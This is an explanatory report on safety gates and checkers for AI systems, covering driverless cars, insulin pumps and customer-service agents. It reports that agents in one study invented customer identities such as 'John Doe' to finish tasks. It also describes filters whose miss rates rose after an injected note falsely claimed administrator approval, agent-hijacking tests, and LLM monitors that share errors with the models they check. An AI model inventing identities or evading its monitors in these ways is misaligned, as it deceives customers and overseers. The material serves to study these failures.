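The robot instructions averaged nine words. Saha and colleagues also tried their system on Virginia's driving code, whose sections averaged 273 words. The four first-draft formulas had the same meaning for 87% of the robot instructions but only 25% of the code's sections.

Earlier researchers had identified 114 sections that apply to driverless cars and translated six of them by hand. Saha and colleagues worked on the other 108. The system arrived at a formula for 107 of them, but one of those formulas forbade nothing. For each of the remaining 106, software produced a shortest sequence of events that breaks the formula, and the researchers judged whether that sequence also breaks the law. It did in 89 cases, or 84%.

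This test can expose a formula that forbids something legal, but not one that allows something illegal. Virginia's law on aggressive driving lists several behaviours, including speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. The formula forbids "aggressive driving" without listing any of them, so a car has nothing to measure. The researchers trace the problem to the list of 352 basic facts from which the system builds its formulas. A language model wrote the list and often left out the distances, speeds, named roads and counties that the law mentions, so the formulas lack them too.

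A formula can also lose the timing of a duty. Drivers in Virginia have to pull over for an emergency vehicle "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit", but the formula replaces this phrase with "eventually". A car that ignored an ambulance and pulled over ten minutes after it had gone would satisfy the formula. The translation, which Saha and colleagues present as a success, does capture the exception for police directions and the duty to stay stopped until the vehicle has passed. But because "eventually" sets no deadline, a gate can't enforce the duty to pull over while the ambulance is still behind the car.

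The school-bus law is easier to translate, because "stay stopped until the bus has finished loading" matches the logic's "until" operator. The hard part is still detecting the bus and its lights.

### Amazon's policy checker

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, already sells a service that translates policies into logic. Its developers, An, Bayless and colleagues, describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model first turns a policy document into logical rules, which the customer's experts can inspect and correct. When a chatbot later answers a question about the policy, several language models separately translate the answer into logic. If the translations differ in meaning, the service reports that the answer is ambiguous. If they agree, a logic solver similar to the one in Agent-C checks whether the answer follows from the rules.

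In one example, a senior asks whether $35.40 is enough to enter a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The solver finds that it is enough, because visitors can buy park credit at a discount, and with $15 of credit the total cost is $35.34. Two of Anthropic's language models had wrongly accepted the chatbot's answer.

The developers measured the drawbacks of this caution in their own test, which contained 558 answers that did not follow from the policy and 1,131 that did.

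| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations that must agree | 10 (1.8%) | 169 (15%) |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 27 (4.8%) | 317 (28%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, with extended reasoning | 49 (8.8%) | 622 (55%) |

If a hospital used the strictest version as a gate, the gate would let through 1.8% of wrong answers and block 85% of correct ones. An and colleagues report 99.4% "soundness" for this version, but they count wrong approvals as a share of all decisions, so a service that rejected every answer would score 100%. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) advertises "up to 99% accuracy", but in the developers' test the strictest version classified only 42.4% of the answers correctly.

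The developers chose this trade-off because they consider a wrong approval worse than a wrong rejection. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service reports its findings without blocking anything, and the customer decides what to do with them. A hospital could send the rejected answers to a pharmacist, but the pharmacist would then have to read most of the correct answers too.

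### Clinical guidelines and vague rules

Clinical guidelines are harder to translate into formal logic than simple rules such as park fees. AWS limits a source document to 50,000 characters and warns that nested conditions may not translate cleanly. It also warns that the solver may run out of time on formulas with exponents. The standard equation for estimating kidney function contains exponents, so a hospital would have to calculate the result separately and give it to the solver as a fact.

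Vague wording is a deeper problem. A guideline might advise doctors to "consider a lower dose in frail patients", but neither "consider" nor "frail" has an agreed cutoff. Zheng and colleagues' proposal avoids part of the problem by making only firm contraindications absolute. *interwhen* (2026), which describes a system that writes checking programs for AI agents, gives "respond as soon as possible" as another example. It adds that inspecting the programs requires expertise.

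Software can catch some errors in translating instructions into formal rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a language model writes the rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source language for access permissions. A program then rejects rules that have faulty syntax or contradict one another. A separate check covers whether the rules reflect the spirit of the original instructions, which requires judgement and cannot be settled by checking syntax.

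Translation errors weaken the case for proven checkers, masks and verification before deployment, because their guarantees cover the formula and not the original sentence. They strengthen the case for learned filters, which can work from the sentence itself. But the doctors who label a filter's examples still have to decide which patients are frail, so any disagreement about what "frail" means will show up in the labels.

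Written rules also support the case for human oversight, because an expert can review a rule once instead of reviewing every output. Ferrando argues that nobody should accept machine-written rules at face value. But even a faithful translation covers only the rules that someone thought to write. The harmful answers that got through Wu and colleagues' gates broke none of their rules.

### Missing and false facts

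Ray's theorem about which rules a gate can enforce assumes that every fact the gate receives is correct. Suppose a hospital's rule forbids penicillin for patients who are allergic to it, and doctors order it for 1,000 such patients. If the allergy is missing from 30 of their records, a gate with perfect logic will still let those 30 orders through, a miss rate of 3%. Proofs about the gate's logic cannot lower that rate.

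A gate also can't detect a problem that its rules have no term for. AWS gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. The service might accept the claim as valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine.

Designers can choose how a gate treats missing information. An empty allergy field may mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked. If the rule requires an explicit entry of "no known allergies", the gate will block the order until someone records an answer. This reduces the miss rate but causes more false blocks, and the gate will still accept a wrong entry. Similarly, a car can treat every object it can't identify as an obstacle.

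Another risk is that the AI supplies the facts used to check it. Dantas and colleagues compared seven systems for verifying or enforcing rules on AI agents. Six didn't address whether the credentials an agent supplies are genuine, and the seventh, Agent-C, only partly did. A hospital's gate should therefore get the patient's identity from the hospital's own records, not from the agent.

Another weakness of filters is that they read text an attacker may be able to change. Ray added a short note to this text claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, but left the action itself unchanged. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 filters in this test. A counter that reads the amount directly from the payment would ignore the note, so this result favours fixed rules when the relevant fact is a number. A car has no such number for "pedestrian ahead",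 so it has to rely on its sensors and perception software.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

Perception software can fail, and may give no sign of it, when a scene is unlike its training images. Examples include a pedestrian in a bulky costume and a street in heavy snow. Engineers can add a monitor that scores how unusual each input is and triggers the fallback when the score is too high.

Conformal methods can set a filter's threshold from known violations, and they can also set the alarm threshold for a monitor that detects unfamiliar images. Suppose engineers score 999 familiar images by how unusual they are and sound an alarm whenever a new image ranks among the 10 most unusual of the 1,000. A new familiar image then has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm. At ten images a second, that averages one false alarm every ten seconds, so a car would need a much stricter threshold or would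 have to wait for several alarms in a row. The false-alarm rate doesn't measure how many unfamiliar scenes the monitor would catch. To estimate that, engineers would need a representative sample of unfamiliar scenes, which is hard to collect because nobody knows in advance what they will look like.

There is little evidence that such monitors work well enough for medicine or driving. Ferrando cites conformal monitors and others designed to tolerate changes in the data, but his paper is a research agenda and reports no new measurements. He lists reliable operation under changed conditions as an open problem. Hakim and colleagues tested one such monitor, a score for rejecting documents that aren't side-effect reports, but they had few unsuitable documents to test it on.

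A related kind of monitor predicts violations from past behaviour. Dantas and colleagues describe ProbGuard, which learns from recorded runs how a system tends to move between states, then estimates the chance that it will reach a forbidden one. In driving tests, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. In tests with household agents, it reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agents still completed 80% of their tasks. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the driving result as very low, citing limitations in the study, its narrow test setting and the lack of a second study. ProbGuard also needs recorded runs from the same kind of setting, so its estimates are likely to be least reliable in unfamiliar situations.

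If these monitors can be made reliable, they would help both Simplex designs and human oversight by showing when to stop trusting the facts behind a rule. They would be more useful for cars than for hospital records. A record with a missing allergy looks the same as the record of a patient who has none, so a monitor would not flag it. A nurse could still ask the patient.

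## Does blocking an output lead to a safe outcome?

A gate can be sound and still have a fallback that injures someone. Ray's theorem about which rules a gate can enforce treats a block as having no effect on the world. Ray acknowledges that this is a simplification, which leaves out delays, retries and everything else a block can set off. It is reasonable for an email that is never sent, but less so for a car that stops in a traffic lane or a pump that withholds insulin long enough to make its wearer seriously ill.

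Waymo's trouble with school buses is a well-documented example from public roads. In the incidents that officials have described in detail, the car first slowed or stopped, as it should have.

### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta and met a school bus that was letting children off. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, passed near the children and drove down the other side, past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

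By late November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road when it passed the bus. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo announced a recall in early December but wouldn't suspend the service.

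NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the defect. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

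In the two-state monitor described earlier, only the bus's signals can end the "hold" state, but in Waymo's software a courtesy rule could end it too. Both rules are sensible, and tests of either one alone might well have found nothing wrong. The courtesy rule was in the software before August, but according to Waymo it caused this behaviour only after the predictions changed.

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company sent a fix to the cars between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, staying still for a school bus takes precedence over getting out of the way. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 cars, all of which already had the fix. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect and said it had caused no collisions.

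Those 12 citations cover fewer than half of the incidents known at the time. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reported 20 in Austin and six in Atlanta by 5 December. Some incidents may never have led to a citation, so the gap doesn't prove that there was a second cause. But the violations continued, and by late January Austin had recorded 23 and Atlanta nine, according to Blad's (2026) *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. Atlanta's count also starts in May 2025, three months before the faulty release.

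At least one of the later violations happened in a different way. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of it. The report is from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes non-binding recommendations. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on an undivided street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

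The car's first response was correct, and it would have obeyed the law if it had done nothing more. The handoff replaced that safe fallback with a wrong answer. Nearly six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo what role remote assistants play around stopped buses and what criteria they or the car may use to decide to drive on.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the incidents after it. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that 2,895 cars are involved and quotes Waymo as saying that it has significantly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026.

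Opening a query doesn't mean that NHTSA has found the fix inadequate. The number of later incidents doesn't show that the cars got worse, because school districts were by then watching for them. Waymo's reply is also limited, because the months since March include the summer holidays and a citation requires someone to record the violation. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses.

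Waymo also says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Its chief safety officer said in a statement to CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that people in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Checking either claim would require knowing how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars had encountered, a figure NHTSA has asked the company to supply.

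Koopman asks more broadly when a company should take its cars off the road because they are known to be breaking a rule. Waymo could have kept its cars away from schools at certain hours, put safety drivers in them or routed them around the buses. It did limit its service the following spring over a similar fault, the subject of a separate recall, in which software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026). While a permanent fix was in development, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on where its cars could operate.

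### Uber, Cruise and the San Francisco power cut

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back its response for one second, in which a car travelling at 40 mph covers about 18 metres. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard. It had also disabled the Volvo's factory emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The fallback was the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone.

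A fallback that is normally safe can cause harm, as it did in Cruise's accident in October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, which is meant to get a damaged car out of traffic. The woman was underneath, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet. The next month, Cruise filed a recall report with NHTSA that gave the remedy as making the car stay where it is after a collision of this kind.

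A fallback that works for one car can also fail when hundreds of cars use it together. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it's safe to go. The company says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that some replies came late, and the waiting cars made the congestion worse.

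### What software agents do after a block

Road incidents show how a fallback can fail, but they don't show its success rate. Researchers have measured that rate for AI agents doing tasks such as booking flights, handling orders and sending messages. None of the tests involve medicine or driving, so the percentages don't carry over to hospitals or cars.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models 165 customer-service tasks from an airline and a shop. They ran each task three times with each of three designs. In the first, the agent acted unchecked. In the other two, a second copy of the model, the verifier, checked each proposed action. One verifier applied general good sense, and the other also had the company's written policy. When a verifier rejected an action, it gave a reason, and the agent could try again.

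In the shop tasks, the verifiers stopped 94.1% of the larger model's non-compliant proposals, but very few tasks ended safely. The table compares the unrestricted agent with the one whose verifier had the policy. A task counts as safe only if the agent reached the right result without breaking a rule.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
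|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The highest safe rate in the study was 5.3%, for the smaller model on airline tasks with the general verifier. The verifier didn't cause these low rates, since the agents did no better without it. This suggests that blocking bad actions doesn't by itself produce good ones. Verification also made the work more expensive, because agents with verifiers processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

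Most of the larger model's violations in the shop were invented identities. In one conversation, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345. The lookup succeeded, and the agent completed the task in an account that the customer had never shown to be theirs. Across the three designs, 93.7% of this model's shop conversations contained an invented identifier. Even if the rate was 100% without a verifier, it was at least 90% with a verifier. This seems inconsistent with a verifier that stops 94% of violations. The most likely explanation is that the two figures count different things, because a verifier that only reads text can't easily tell where an identifier came from.

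Agents rarely recovered from a block. Sah and colleagues report that about 21% of the larger model's blocked conversations on airline tasks still ended in success, and almost none did after safety-related blocks in the shop. Allowing more attempts would have made little difference, since only one task succeeded among the 28 conversations in which the verifier rejected three proposals in a row for the same reason. After the third rejection, the software let the agent's last proposal through, which would be unacceptable in a hospital.

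Better models may recover much more often. Soteria completed most of its airline and shop tasks within the rules when it used Claude Opus 4.6, which is far more capable than either of these models. Sah and colleagues also caution that larger models may behave differently.

Ray ran a more direct test by giving one agent the same 949 tasks with and without a filter. The tasks included attempts to hijack the agent.

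| Filter | Calls stopped | Successful attacks | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 of 949 | 25.4% |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 of 949 | 24.3% |
| Model with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 of 949 | 18.0% |

The 3-billion-parameter filter's result is unimpressive given how many calls it blocked. A gate that blocked 78% of calls at random would cut 45 attacks to about 10 if each attack needed one call, and to about two if each needed two. The larger filter was more selective, but its drop from 45 to 30 could be due to chance.

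In a separate rerun of 389 tasks, Ray compared the outcomes task by task. With the smaller filter, 34 attacks succeeded only when it was absent, and five succeeded only when it was present. With the larger filter, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray regards the attacks that succeeded only with a filter as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. This effect is plausible, since a blocked agent looks for another way to finish its task and may come across the attacker's instructions. But an agent whose answers vary between runs would produce some of these cases anyway, and an almost useless filter combined with a lot of random variation might produce a split of 29 to 22.

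### Why recordings made without a gate aren't enough

A developer can run a gate over recordings of the system without it and count the violations it would have stopped, but this count predicts how the gate will perform only if the system would have carried on in the same way after a block. The recordings can't show whether it would have, because they contain no blocks.

Suppose two chatbots each give the same piece of forbidden advice once and then end the conversation. Their recordings are identical, so a developer can't tell from them how either chatbot would respond to being blocked. The developer now adds a filter with a 5% miss rate. The first chatbot stops when the filter blocks it, so the advice reaches the patient 5% of the time. The second rewords the advice and tries again, up to ten times in all. If the filter has the same chance of missing each version, the advice reaches the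 patient 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, of the time.

Ray proves a general form of this. Two systems can behave identically without a gate and receive identical scores from the filter, yet need different amounts of blocking to stay safe. So no statistical method can determine the trade-off between safety and usefulness under a gate using only the filter's scores and recordings made without a gate, however much of this data there is.

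The same mathematics gives a rule for when to block at all. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action breaks the rule, λ the cost of a violation and *w* the cost of stopping a good action. Let Γ be the difference in expected later costs, those after blocking less those after allowing. The best gate blocks when

λ*p* − *w*(1 − *p*) ≥ Γ

Ordinary thresholds assume that Γ is zero. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* = 0.2, λ = 100 and *w* = 5. The left side is 20 − 4 = 16, so a gate that leaves out later losses would block the action. But if blocking would stop a car on a railway crossing and add 40 to the expected later losses, allowing the action is better, because 40 is more than 16. It is hard to agree on the size of these losses, but a developer who leaves Γ out is still setting it to zero.

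Estimating Γ requires running the system with the gate on, in simulation or under supervision, and recording what follows each block. Letting the gate use that history can also help. In a two-step example that Ray solved exactly, a gate that used everything so far had about half the cost of one with a fixed threshold, at the same 5% risk level.

### Designing what happens next

To improve the low recovery rates, Sah and colleagues suggest that a verifier should give a specific next step with each rejection. This worked in one case in their records, where an agent was about to refund a ticket that didn't qualify. The verifier blocked the refund, explained which condition it failed and recommended a transfer to a member of staff. The agent offered the transfer and, after some argument from the customer, made it. To catch invented identities, the researchers propose an exact check that every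 identifier in a request appeared in the results of an earlier lookup. That would stop an agent from making up an order number, but an agent that can look people up under invented names would need a further check on what the customer had said.

A recovery plan is also an output, so it needs the same check as any other, like the planner's second attempt in *Synergistic Simplex*. Cruise's car pulled over without an effective check for a person underneath it. Engineers can verify each fallback thoroughly, as with the backup in Simplex, and list the conditions under which it is safe.

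Those conditions vary by situation, so a single default such as "stop" isn't enough. The following list illustrates where a design for the car and the insulin pump might start.

| Situation | Safer default | Dangerous default |
|---|---|---|
| Car facing a bus with flashing lights | Stay stopped | Drive on after a time limit |
| Car on a railway crossing | Clear the crossing | Stop |
| Car that may have hit a person | Stay still and call for help | Pull over |
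| Pump, glucose low and falling | Suspend insulin | Keep the previous rate |
| Pump, glucose high, proposed dose over the cap | Give the largest permitted dose | Give nothing for hours |

The machine still has to work out which row applies, and Cruise's software got that wrong. When the situation is unclear, the designer should choose the default whose failure does the least harm. After any collision that the car's system can't fully explain, that default is usually to stay still.

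The same reasoning applies to what a remote assistant is allowed to change. If an assistant wrongly says that a parked bus has its lights flashing, the passengers lose a few minutes, but if the assistant wrongly says that the lights are off, the car may drive on while a child is in the road. A car could therefore stay stopped on one person's word but require stronger evidence before it drives on, such as a second opinion or a camera view in which the stop arm is clearly folded away. Some cars would then wait needlessly behind parked buses and delay other drivers.

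Remote help also has to work when many cars request it at once. Suppose a company has 20 remote assistants who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, or 40 requests a minute in total. On a normal day, with ten requests a minute, hardly any car waits. If a power cut makes 600 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits 15 minutes. Hiring enough people to answer all 600 at once would be far too expensive, so the designer has to limit the number of requests instead. One answer about a junction where the traffic lights are out could serve every car that arrives there. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo said it would give its cars information about outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Cars in dangerous positions could also go to the front of the queue. A car that gets no reply within a set time needs a default action. At a dark signal, it can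 proceed as it would at a four-way stop, but at a stopped school bus it has to keep waiting.

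## Do the checker and the system fail together, and how much testing is enough?

Suppose an insulin program proposes a dangerous dose once in 1,000 decisions, and its checker gives a wrong verdict once in 1,000. If their errors are independent, a dangerous dose reaches the patient once in 1,000,000 decisions. But if the checker misses 10% of the dangerous doses the program proposes, one reaches the patient once in 10,000 decisions, a hundred times as often. The checker's overall error rate can be the same in both cases, so an engineer who measures the two components separately can't tell which case applies.

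### Why failures coincide

Two components can fail together even if separate teams built them, because some cases are hard for both. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the mathematics. Suppose that 1% of cases are hard, that the program and the checker each fail on 10% of the hard ones, and that neither ever fails on the rest. Each then fails once in 1,000 cases overall. On a hard case, they fail together 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, which comes to one case in 10,000. In general,

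P(both fail) = *p*<sub>A</sub>*p*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

where *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the overall failure rates, and θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are each component's chance of failing on a particular case. The covariance is positive when the same cases tend to be hard for both. In this example it is 99 times as large as the product.

The simplest reason the checker and the system fail together is a shared sensor. If low sun blinds a car's only camera, neither the driving software nor the monitor can detect the school bus's lights. Bansal and colleagues count lane detection and obstacle detection as independent even when both use the same sensor data, but glare could make both wrong at once.

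Components can also share a mistaken requirement. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the aircraft used the one its software rated healthier. A fault kept that computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel and could raise a low-fuel warning, but the warning system discarded its signal unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace the loss of both the pumping and the alarm to a flawed idea of what counted as "healthy".

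### When language models check language models

A checker and a system can also fail together because they share training data or a base model. This matters most for filters, since many are language models that check other language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

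Recent models' errors also overlap heavily. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in 400 pairs with known answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors were independent, a second model would be wrong on about 8% of the pairs that the first got wrong. The measured correlation of 0.56 implies about 60%.

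Buying the checker from another vendor may not help much. In the same tests, the correlation averaged 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Google models. It was only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. But the small models were wrong on about a third of the pairs, so a small model used as the checker would still miss more than 40% of a leading model's errors.

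Adding more judges brings little new information when their errors are correlated. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. By this formula, ten small open judges in Hossain and colleagues' main test were worth about 3.5, though the researchers warn that the number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. They were worth about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

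Kohli also checked whether hard items explained the shared errors. Difficulty, measured by disagreement among 100 human annotators, accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy on the main dataset. This suggests the models share tendencies, such as answering "contradiction" too often. But items that are easy for people may still be hard for every model, and some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

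These tests compare judges with one another. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) is closer to how a gate works, because language models check other models' solutions to problems. It found that models tend to accept wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, and that this tendency is stronger the more similar the two models are. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from a checker of another family. That is a reason to avoid the design in *The Verifier Tax*, where a second copy of the agent's own model checked its actions.

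Similarity between models can also distort a safety comparison. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had a large Qwen model grade other models' answers. It graded 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51% against 41%.

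Using a different kind of trained judge may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for grading, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the grading models. The researchers couldn't tell whether this overlap came from shared training or something else, such as unstated conventions among the human graders.

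None of these experiments measured how often a gate misses dangerous doses or driving errors, but they do show that we can't simply assume two language models fail independently. To learn its filter's miss rate, a hospital needs to test the filter on violations produced by the chatbot it will check.

### A checker that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby identified a special case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor has to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its engineers might plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

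Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the chance that the complex system fails on a random demand. Let *q*<sub>B</sub> be the chance that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The argument has three steps.

1. If the simple system is perfect, the pair never fails.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex system does.
3. The simple system either has a fault or doesn't, whichever demand arrives. Knowing that it has one therefore doesn't change the chance that the complex system fails on this demand.

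It follows that

P(both fail) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *q*<sub>B</sub>

Suppose the insulin pump's AI proposes a dose above the cap once in 1,000 decisions, and there is a 1% chance that the gate contains a fault. An excessive dose then gets through at most once in 100,000 decisions. Hard cases don't invalidate this calculation, because the 1% is the chance that the gate contains any fault at all, not the chance that it fails on a typical dose.

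The meaning of the 1% is less clear. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining every program that developers might have written for the task using the same methods. The probability of imperfection is the share of those programs with a fault. But the developers write only one program, and nobody can count the others, so in practice the 1% is an assessor's degree of belief that the program has a fault, after studying the design, the proofs and the tests.

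This is hard to justify to a sceptic. A formal proof shows that the program matches its specification, but perfection also requires the specification to be right. Littlewood and Rushby consider probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but admit that nobody had experience in assessing them. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues weaken the requirement to "quasi-perfect", a failure rate so low that it is practically as good as perfection.

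An assessor also has to allow for mistakes that affect both components, such as a wrong cap in the patient's settings. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for these:

P(both fail) ≤ *C* + *p*<sub>A</sub> × *q*<sub>B</sub>

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, partly because British nuclear assessors advise against claiming a lower figure for common causes. With the values above, the total is 2 in 100,000. If engineers improved *p*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> to 1 in 10,000 each, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would stay just above 1 in 100,000.

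In medicine and transport, *C* can be much larger. In the earlier allergy example, missing records alone would put it at 3%. The two-state school-bus monitor could well have perfect logic, but it gets its "active signals" from a trained model that nobody can plausibly claim is perfect. The bound is therefore most useful for rules about numbers that the machine controls itself, such as the insulin cap.

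Rushby and another dependability researcher, Robin Bloomfield, apply this way of thinking to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They recommend putting simpler, conventionally engineered guards around AI components, because nobody understands those components well enough to assure them directly. They accept that a car's guard may need AI to detect other road users, and suggest using diverse designs and narrow operating conditions to limit the trust placed in it. Their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), argues for assuring the "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". The advice is sound for a pump, but for a car it depends on how diverse the perception systems really are. The results for language models suggest that engineers should measure this diversity before they rely on it.

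### How far failure-free testing goes

An engineer who tests the system and its checker together does not need to know whether they fail independently of each other. If the pair fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

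Aviation needs far lower failure rates, and the usual limit for a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby explain this limit using a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If a catastrophe can happen in 100 ways and none should be expected in the fleet's lifetime, each can occur at most about once in a billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

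*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) made this limit well known. Both concluded that testing can't establish such rates before a system enters service. Littlewood and Rushby put the practical limit at about one failure in 10,000 demands. Even that requires 30,000 tests, with cases in the same proportions as in real use, and an oracle that judges every result correctly.

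Testing the checker only on the system's failures doesn't by itself reduce the testing needed. Suppose the system fails once in 1,000 cases and the goal is at most one joint failure in 100,000. The checker then has to catch at least 99% of the system's failures, and showing this takes 300 failures with no misses. Collecting 300 failures takes about 300,000 cases, the same number needed to test the pair directly. The approach saves time only if engineers can produce realistic failures faster than they occur in use.

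### What driverless mileage can show

Kalra and Paddock applied the same arithmetic to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

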